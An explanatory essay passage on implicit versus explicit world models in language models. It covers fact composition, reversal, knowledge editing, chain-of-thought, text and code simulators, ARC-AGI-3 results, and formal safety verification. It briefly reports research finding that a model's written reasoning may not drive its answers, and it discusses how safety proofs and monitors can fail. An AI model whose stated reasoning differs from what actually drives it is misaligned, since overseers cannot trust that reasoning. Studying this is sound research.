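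Models can also fail when the facts they need are in the prompt. A 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* reports on models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt stated three people's birth years and, for three others, who was born in the same year as whom. When a question required both kinds of statement, the best models gave the right birth year about half the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time. Most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, answered two- and three-step questions perfectly in Greenblatt's test when the prompt contained a table for each step and repeated the problem.

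### Why can a model know both facts and still fail?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on a large set of artificial facts, some of which also appeared in two-step questions during training. The network learned to answer new two-step questions when the *second* fact had appeared in such training questions. It failed when the second fact had appeared only on its own, although it could recall that fact perfectly.

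The explanation lies in where the network looks things up:

1. In a two-step question, the lower layers use the first fact to find the intermediate item, such as the number 37 in the Nobel Prize example.
2. The upper layers then have to use the second fact, starting from that item.
3. But when the network learns a fact on its own, the lower layers find the whole answer, and the upper layers only have to pass it on to the output.
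4. A fact the network has met only on its own is therefore unavailable in the upper layers, where the second step takes place.

The researchers confirmed parts of this account by copying activations between questions. They also found that running the same layers twice remedies the problem, because the second step can then use the layers where the network stored the fact.

This remedy may not be enough with ordinary training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested models on questions that require combining two facts, where the item linking the facts never appeared in a two-step training example. An existing looped design answered almost none of these questions, while two new designs answered nearly all of them when training rewarded only the final answer. But when a new design was trained to predict every token, as language models are, its accuracy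 rose and then declined, although it could still recall both facts.

The account fits the results for larger models fairly well. Familiar facts appear in many roles in ordinary text, which may explain why Claude could connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin in Anthropic's experiment. An invented fact that appears only in a narrow fine-tuning set is not used in such varied ways.

### Changing one fact

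When researchers edited GPT-J to say that Sundar Pichai worked for Apple, its representation of Google stayed the same. The RippleEdits benchmark systematically tests whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy, using the edited fact as the first of two steps. It should also answer "Rome" when asked which city has Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower, using the edited fact as the second step.

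*SUIT* (2025) compares three methods for editing a model's weights, using 100 edits about well-known subjects:

| Method | Edited fact as first step (%) | Edited fact as second step (%) | Other logical consequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 25.6 | 0.0 | 18.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| SUIT | 49.7 | 0.0 | 25.7 |

All three methods score zero when the edited fact is the second step, as one would expect from Zhang and colleagues' explanation. But the zeros may also reflect a small number of usable questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that scores on this benchmark cover only the edits that worked in the first place. In its own tests, that left 18 to 99 edits, depending on the model and method.

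*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes how an edit can also have unintended effects on seemingly unrelated facts because the network represents them similarly to the edited fact. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models handle the consequences of edits better, and that edits about very familiar subjects cause more logical errors.

These failures are as much evidence about the editing methods as about the models, which don't normally learn by having someone overwrite a single association. An explicit table can fail in the same way, as Ann's would if it listed a room for every object. A language model has probably read both that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that it is in France, and may have stored both facts.

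### Which failures persist?

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if a model could usually supply it at the point where it appears in the original article. They counted it as *known* if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two in the original direction and two in reverse.

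GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent. The definition of "known" is strict, since one failed question out of four disqualifies a fact. The models had particular trouble with obscure facts and reverse questions. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't use directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also finds that reasoning helps models, especially weaker ones, recall facts.

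In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the reversed fact but can't produce it. A simpler possibility is that the models work from the answer options. If a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and lists Oasis, the model can start from "Oasis" and check the fact in the direction it learned.

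Models that reason can supply such options themselves. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and then rewarded it for reasoning its way to correct answers. After this training, it combined two facts about as well as it did when all the facts were in its prompt. The skill also carried over to other new facts that it had never practised reasoning about. On reversals with no indirect route to the answer, it could propose candidates and check them. This worked much better than chance, but the checks were unreliable, so it still did much worse than with the facts in its prompt.

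### Two entries for one fact

Changes to training can remove much of the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, got about 80 per cent of answers right on a reversal task where Llama got none. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success rate from near zero to 50 per cent by changing only its fine-tuning data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that a model's later answers improved when inferences it had drawn from facts in its prompt were added to the training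 data.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined whether a model repaired to answer reversed questions stores one fact that it can use in both directions. It studied training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence, so the model sometimes has to predict the name from the description. Models trained this way answered between 17 and 100 per cent of reversed questions correctly, depending on the method and the data. When the researchers never hid the name, accuracy fell to zero.

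The models' representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe found no distinctive relation between them. In one type of model, the difference between the representations of a fact and its reverse resembled the difference between those of a fact and an unrelated one. This suggests that the models had stored the fact and its reverse separately, though a linear probe would miss a more complicated connection.

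### Is explicitness what the models lack?

"The model knows this fact" can therefore mean three different things:

- The model *holds* the fact, because it can reproduce it in some setting, such as the passage where it first read it.
- The model can *retrieve* the fact by a particular route, such as from the name to the description.
- The fact is *available*, meaning the model can reach it from either end, compare it, combine it with others and carry a change through to its consequences.

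Ordinary training is very good at the first, fairly good at the second when the text is varied, and unreliable at the third. This supports one part of the case for explicit representation, that a system should store facts separately from any particular use, because language models often don't. Prompts and written steps help by putting the fact in text that attention can search from any direction.

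But the results don't show that written symbols are the only remedy. No sentence given to GPT-3.5 identified City 50337 as Paris, yet the model could often name the city and use other facts about it. Running the same layers twice made stored facts available for a second step without any written steps. The failures can be traced to what training rewards and where the network stores its facts, not to a lack of symbols.

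Cyc's specialised reasoners also keep redundant copies of facts, so storing a fact twice doesn't in principle make a language model worse than an explicit system. But Cyc can derive its copies from a common source, while the repaired language models seem to have learned each direction separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues propose training methods that would make a model learn both directions when it is taught one. A network trained this way could recall a fact in either direction, and the fact would still exist only in its weights.

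## When does writing the model out help?

Allen-Zhu and Li's networks were much better at comparing two people's degree subjects when they wrote the subjects down first. A model can also write out a series of steps, notes about a situation, a description of the rules, or a program that implements them. Each of these makes a different part of a world model explicit.

### How many updates fit in one pass?

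Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under cup 2. Someone swaps cups 2 and 4, then 1 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 3. A language model that writes a line after each swap could produce this:

| Swap | Written line |
|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | the ball is under 4 |
| 1 and 4 | the ball is under 1 |
| 3 and 5 | the ball is under 1 |
| 1 and 3 | the ball is under 3 |

The model needs only the previous line and the fourth swap to write the last line. Even the thousandth line of a longer game would require only the line before it and one swap. Each line stores the state and goes back into the network as input, so the model can use all its layers for the next update.

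A model that answers immediately has to process every swap in a single pass. Some of the networks trained on permutations used a pairwise method, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and twenty for about a million. Because the number of layers is fixed, this method fails when the sequence of swaps is long enough.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out what written steps add in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). Their results depend on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, *n*:

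| Written steps before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most what a fixed number of parallel rounds of simple counting can compute |
| About log *n* | Only slightly more |
| Proportional to *n* | The behaviour of any machine with a fixed, finite number of states |
| Up to a polynomial in *n* | Exactly what an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a small change to how the layers rescale their inputs. The third row covers the walker on a line, the five cups, and Ann's key if the number of rooms and containers is fixed.

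The limit in the first row does not apply to games with up to four cups, which have shortcuts that need only a fixed number of rounds. With five cups, most complexity theorists believe that no such shortcut exists, but nobody has proved it. The theorems also concern what a model could do with some setting of its weights, not whether training finds that setting. A model with a hundred layers has enough for the pairwise method on any game that people would play, so if it loses track after twenty swaps, it has probably not learned the method.

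The results explain why it matters at which layer the state becomes available. A written description of the state enters at the first layer. When researchers trained chess networks to make the board readable, it was ready only at the last layer, and the networks' play hardly improved.

### Is written reasoning a world model?

The lines about the ball are explicit, since anyone can read or change them. But they record only part of the state and leave out what is under the other cups. They also depend on the rule that a swap moves the ball, which stays in the weights, just as Ann's table needed a procedure to apply it. A chain of thought therefore usually records only part of the state, and the rest of the world model, if there is one, is implicit.

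A written line may also have no effect on the answer. If someone changes the third line to "the ball is under 5", a model that relies on its own writing should end with 5, because the last swap doesn't involve that cup. This is an intervention like those on Othello-GPT, except that it changes text instead of activations. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. In some cases the mistakes had little effect. So we can't assume that a model uses a representation just because it's written in plain English.

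### Simulating a world in text

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to replace an environment. The model receives an agent's past actions and observations together with its next action, then writes what the agent would observe and whether the task is complete. For training, the researchers recorded 40,000 to 70,000 runs of GPT-4o in each of the four original environments below.

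The table compares a small model after this training with a much stronger one that had seen only three examples. Accuracy is the percentage of next observations the model predicted exactly.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Consistency ratio, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 77.0 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (school science) | 73.1 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
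| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1 | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7 | 79.1 | 0.67 |

The consistency ratio tests the simulation on whole tasks. An agent works through a task inside the simulation, and the researchers replay its actions in the original environment. They divide the success rate of these replays by the agent's success rate when it works in the original environment directly. A ratio near 1 means plans made in the simulation work about as well as those made in the original environment.

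Small errors could easily have ruined long simulations. If a model gets 98.6 per cent of steps right and its errors are independent, only about 65 per cent of 30-step simulations will be error-free. The ratio of 0.91 in SciWorld suggests that many errors don't affect the task or don't cause further errors. In TextWorld, exact matching also understates the model's accuracy, because different sentences can describe the same situation.

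In ALFWorld and SciWorld, where the results were best, the researchers helped the model by giving it a full description of the starting state, so it didn't have to predict what was in a closed drawer. In WebShop, it had to generate the results of each search itself. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results instead, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The model could predict the consequences of actions much better than it could predict facts it hadn't been given.

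The simulations were also less reliable for weaker agents, which did things that GPT-4o would rarely do. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the ratio was 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, training on runs from several agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. As in the taxi and Othello studies, a model handles unusual behaviour better if its training data included some.

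The simulations helped agents, but usually not by much. In WebShop, buying an item ends the task, so the researchers let agents simulate a purchase before making it. With up to two simulated checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7 to 33.3 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 61 to 62 per cent. Allowing 50 checks was usually worse than allowing a few, perhaps because repeated checks led agents into unfamiliar situations. Simulated runs were about as useful as real ones for training a new agent.

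These simulators write out observations, but they contain no list of rules or complete record of the current state. They are good evidence that an implicit model can simulate whole tasks in small worlds with regular rules. Researchers can also make such models more consistent without writing anything out. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* measures how similar a network's activations are for street routes with the same position and destination. The similarity was 0.22 with next-token training, 0.32 when the network predicted four tokens at once, and 0.38 when training also pulled the representations used for these predictions towards the network's actual later activations.

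### Writing the rules as a program

A program can make the rules explicit too. WorldCoder (2024), by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, is an agent that writes a Python program describing its environment and revises the program when its observations contradict it. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) also proposed writing the model as a program, because asking a language model to predict each next state is slow and unreliable. It included 18 environments for testing this approach.

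Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended the approach to two-player games, including some with hidden cards or dice. Their system works as follows:

1. It records five games between players who move at random.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules and these records, and writes a program that lists the legal moves, computes the next state and determines who has won.
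3. The system tests the program against every recorded move and returns any errors to Gemini, which corrects the program. This continues until it passes every test or Gemini has used up 500 calls.
4. Before each real move, a planner uses the program to simulate 1,000 possible continuations.

The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. It had the same rules and records and could reason before each move. These are the numbers of games out of 100 that the program and planner won, with the number that Gemini forfeited in brackets:

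| Game | Planner moves first | Planner moves second |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Connect Four | 100 (2) | 100 (1) |
| New variant of tic-tac-toe | 89 (0) | 93 (0) |
| Backgammon | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| New variant of chess | 100 (92) | 100 (97) |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 91 (16) | 75 (0) |
| Hand of war (new, hidden information) | 35 (16) | 33 (0) |

All the other tic-tac-toe games were draws. In backgammon and the chess variant, nearly every win came from a forfeit, which usually means that Gemini tried an illegal move. The players couldn't see a list of legal moves, so these results show that the program kept track of the rules better than Gemini did, but they show little about which would have played better. Connect Four and the tic-tac-toe variant are better evidence of stronger play. But the planner had both an explicit model and 1,000 simulations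 per move in those games, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The planner did need some model to run the simulations.

Gemini needed few calls to write the program, averaging two to five for four of the five games without hidden information and about 17 for backgammon. The planner then needs only ordinary computing, while a language model that chooses moves itself needs a call for each move. Javier Aguilar Martín later repeated the comparison with newer OpenAI models. The planner won 29 games of Connect Four and lost one, and all the language model calls in his study cost about two dollars. Direct play cost less than a cent per game, so price gave little reason to prefer either method.

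Gin rummy was much harder. After 500 calls, the program still predicted only about three quarters of test moves correctly. The agent using the program easily beat Gemini, but only because Gemini forfeited at least 99 per cent of the games. Against the same planner with the true rules, the agent forfeited 94 per cent. In Hand of war, it lost more games than it won, partly because it forfeited some.

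A successor, *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), aims to teach small language models to write such programs. A standard planner can use these programs immediately, but this works well only if they encode the rules correctly.

### A program that passes its tests

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) asked whether a program that passes every test is good enough for planning. He modified a small war game so that the player with more material won if the game reached its maximum length. This rule decided 2.5 per cent of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones.

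A program without the rule could score perfectly on tests on random games. It was also right about more than 98 per cent of the states that the planner visited, but the states it got wrong were often the ones that decided the game. Over 4,800 games, it scored 40.4 per cent against a planner with the true rules, compared with 49.5 per cent for a fair match.

The expected harm depends on how likely the tests are to miss the rule:

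expected harm = *c*(1 − *r*)^*N*

Here *c* is the loss in win rate when the rule is missing, *r* is the chance that a random game triggers it, and *N* is the number of test games. In this case, *c* is 0.091 and *r* is 0.025. With ten test games, the chance of missing the rule is 78 per cent, and the expected harm is about 0.07. With 100 games, these fall to 8 per cent and 0.007. The formula covers only rules that the tests miss. A language model may also omit a rule from the program even when the rule appears in its examples.

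This happened in his experiments. When the written rules omitted the tiebreak, neither of the two sizes of GPT model he tested worked it out from examples, even when he chose examples that showed it. He concludes that the models translated the rules they were given into code and didn't discover any themselves. The study has one author and covers few games. Newer models have since overtaken the ones it used, so his conclusion may not hold for current systems. The problem with random tests doesn't depend on the model, however.

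He also built a game by hand in which a wrong program made no errors in 8,156 checks but lost every match. Replacing one of 2,000 random test games with a game played by a competent player exposed the fault. This remedy is easy if such a player is available, but there may not be one in an unfamiliar world.

Lehrach and colleagues' detailed results show a similar problem. Their backgammon program was right about 99.9 per cent of test moves, but the planner that used it won only 7 or 8 per cent of games against the same planner with the true rules. The cause isn't clear, and errors in rare positions are only one possibility.

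### Games that come without rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple-looking grid games that come without instructions. Players have to find out what the actions do and how to win, so anyone writing an explicit model has to discover the rules first. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people, so careless experiments lower it.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) describes an agent that writes a game's rules in Python, checks the program against everything it has seen, simplifies it and plans with it. Using GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58.12 per cent and solved 15 of the 25 public games.

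This didn't show which part of the design had helped, so Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a simpler agent. One had to keep a description of the game in ordinary text. The second also had to maintain a program, the third had to keep simplifying that program, and the fourth received tools for checking that it reproduced every recorded frame exactly. These are their average scores on the public games:

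| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Text and program | With simplification | With simplification and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program made the score worse in three of the four rows. The version with checking always did best, though it used far more compute and its lead was sometimes small. Each version played each game only once per setting, so some smaller differences may be due to chance. Using a better model with more reasoning made a larger difference than any of the additions.

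A written description is already an explicit model, so the experiment doesn't compare explicit models with implicit ones. Even the first version could write and run short programs at any time. The results suggest that writing the rules as code brings little benefit by itself, and that much of the benefit comes from checking the code against the evidence. A program can do this check automatically because code, unlike a paragraph, can predict a frame precisely enough to reveal an error in a single square.

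In a follow-up test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the differences nearly disappeared. At the highest effort setting, the text-only version completed every public level with 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. The version with checking scored higher, at about 99 per cent, and also completed every level at a lower effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games, so its training data may have included material about them.

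ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored 62.7 per cent on non-public games with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that sends the model its observations and carries out its actions.

Like the second harness, the Standard harness carries forward any notes that Astra keeps. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's settings keep the reasoning and replace an overlong history with a summary. On the public games, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

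Astra's two scores therefore compare two kinds of memory. They don't show how Astra would perform without notes. They also don't show whether the additional memory contains anything like a world model, because outsiders can't read the retained reasoning. Keeping the reasoning may not be the main cause of the improvement either. Astra still went from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent with the reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting really prevents private reasoning, most of this gain must come from how the harness handles the history. With the better memory, the best run also cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

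ARC Prize found that Astra's notes used a shorthand it invented for each game to record objects, rules, coordinates and unfinished plans. One line, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", describes a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. These notes come closer to an explicit world model than the lines about the ball do, because they contain rules as well as the state. In another harness, where Astra could run code, it wrote models of the games, search programs and, in one game, a tool for comparing its predictions with what happened. Rodionov's prompts required these parts, but nobody required Astra to write them.

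GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the 25 public games suggest that being able to use files and run code matters even more than memory. The model scored 38.3 per cent with its reasoning and history preserved, but completed every level when run as Rodionov's text-only agent, which had permanent files and could run Python. The prompts also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the files or the code.

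### Correcting a model and using it again

Besides improving accuracy, writing a model out can make it easier to correct. When Gemini's program failed a test, the system could show Gemini which prediction was wrong, and Gemini could change the relevant function. Every later calculation that called the function then used the new version. By contrast, researchers' edits to language models often left related facts unchanged. A correction to a program can break something else, but rerunning the tests can catch this.

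Finding a fault in an explicit model still takes work. Cyc's staff could inspect any rule, but there were tens of millions of them. A language model that writes a new library for each game could produce a model that is explicit in principle but too long for anyone to check.

The advantage of explicit models is less clear for transfer. Lehrach and colleagues used one program first to plan and then to train a separate network over ten million simulated moves, which is the kind of reuse that defenders of explicit representation have in mind. But the program for Connect Four doesn't help with backgammon, so Gemini has to write another. Yixia Li and colleagues' implicit household simulator worked almost as well in types of room it had never seen. When they trained one model on several environments, with 1,000 runs from each, it usually did better than models trained on each environment alone.

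### Can people check what a system will do?

The argument for explicit models that depends least on performance comes from safety. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want developers of powerful AI systems to provide a proof that a system is safe, and such a proof needs three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
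- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

A proof can cover every situation in the model, including those nobody has tested. But it has to start from stated assumptions, and activations that nobody can interpret don't provide any. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a trained black-box simulator as the world model, but rank it near the bottom of their scale because people can't check it. They prefer models that experts can audit. A language model could help write these, so people wouldn't have to go back to entering every fact by hand.

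Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the world. For example, from the premises that Ann's key is in the box and that contents move with their container, we could prove that the key will reach the kitchen when the box does. If the key falls through a hole in the box and lands on the hall floor, the proof is still valid, but its conclusion is false.

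If the proof shows that the probability of harm in the model is at most *ε*, and the model's probability for any event differs from the true one by at most *η*, then the true probability of harm is at most *ε* + *η*. Better proofs can reduce *ε*, but only evidence about the world can show that *η* is small. Such evidence can mislead. In Aguilar Martín's war game, the program looked perfect in random play but was wrong in the situations a competent planner would reach.

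An omission is easier to find in an explicit model than in a network's weights, because people can read the model. Someone who knows about boxes can notice that it doesn't mention holes. But readers tend to overlook the same things as the model's writers, and a powerful system may take actions that neither group considered. Rodionov's workspace included a safeguard for such cases, a program that compares each prediction with what happens and stops the plan at the first mismatch. That is enough in a game that can be restarted, but not when the first mismatch is an accident that can't be undone.
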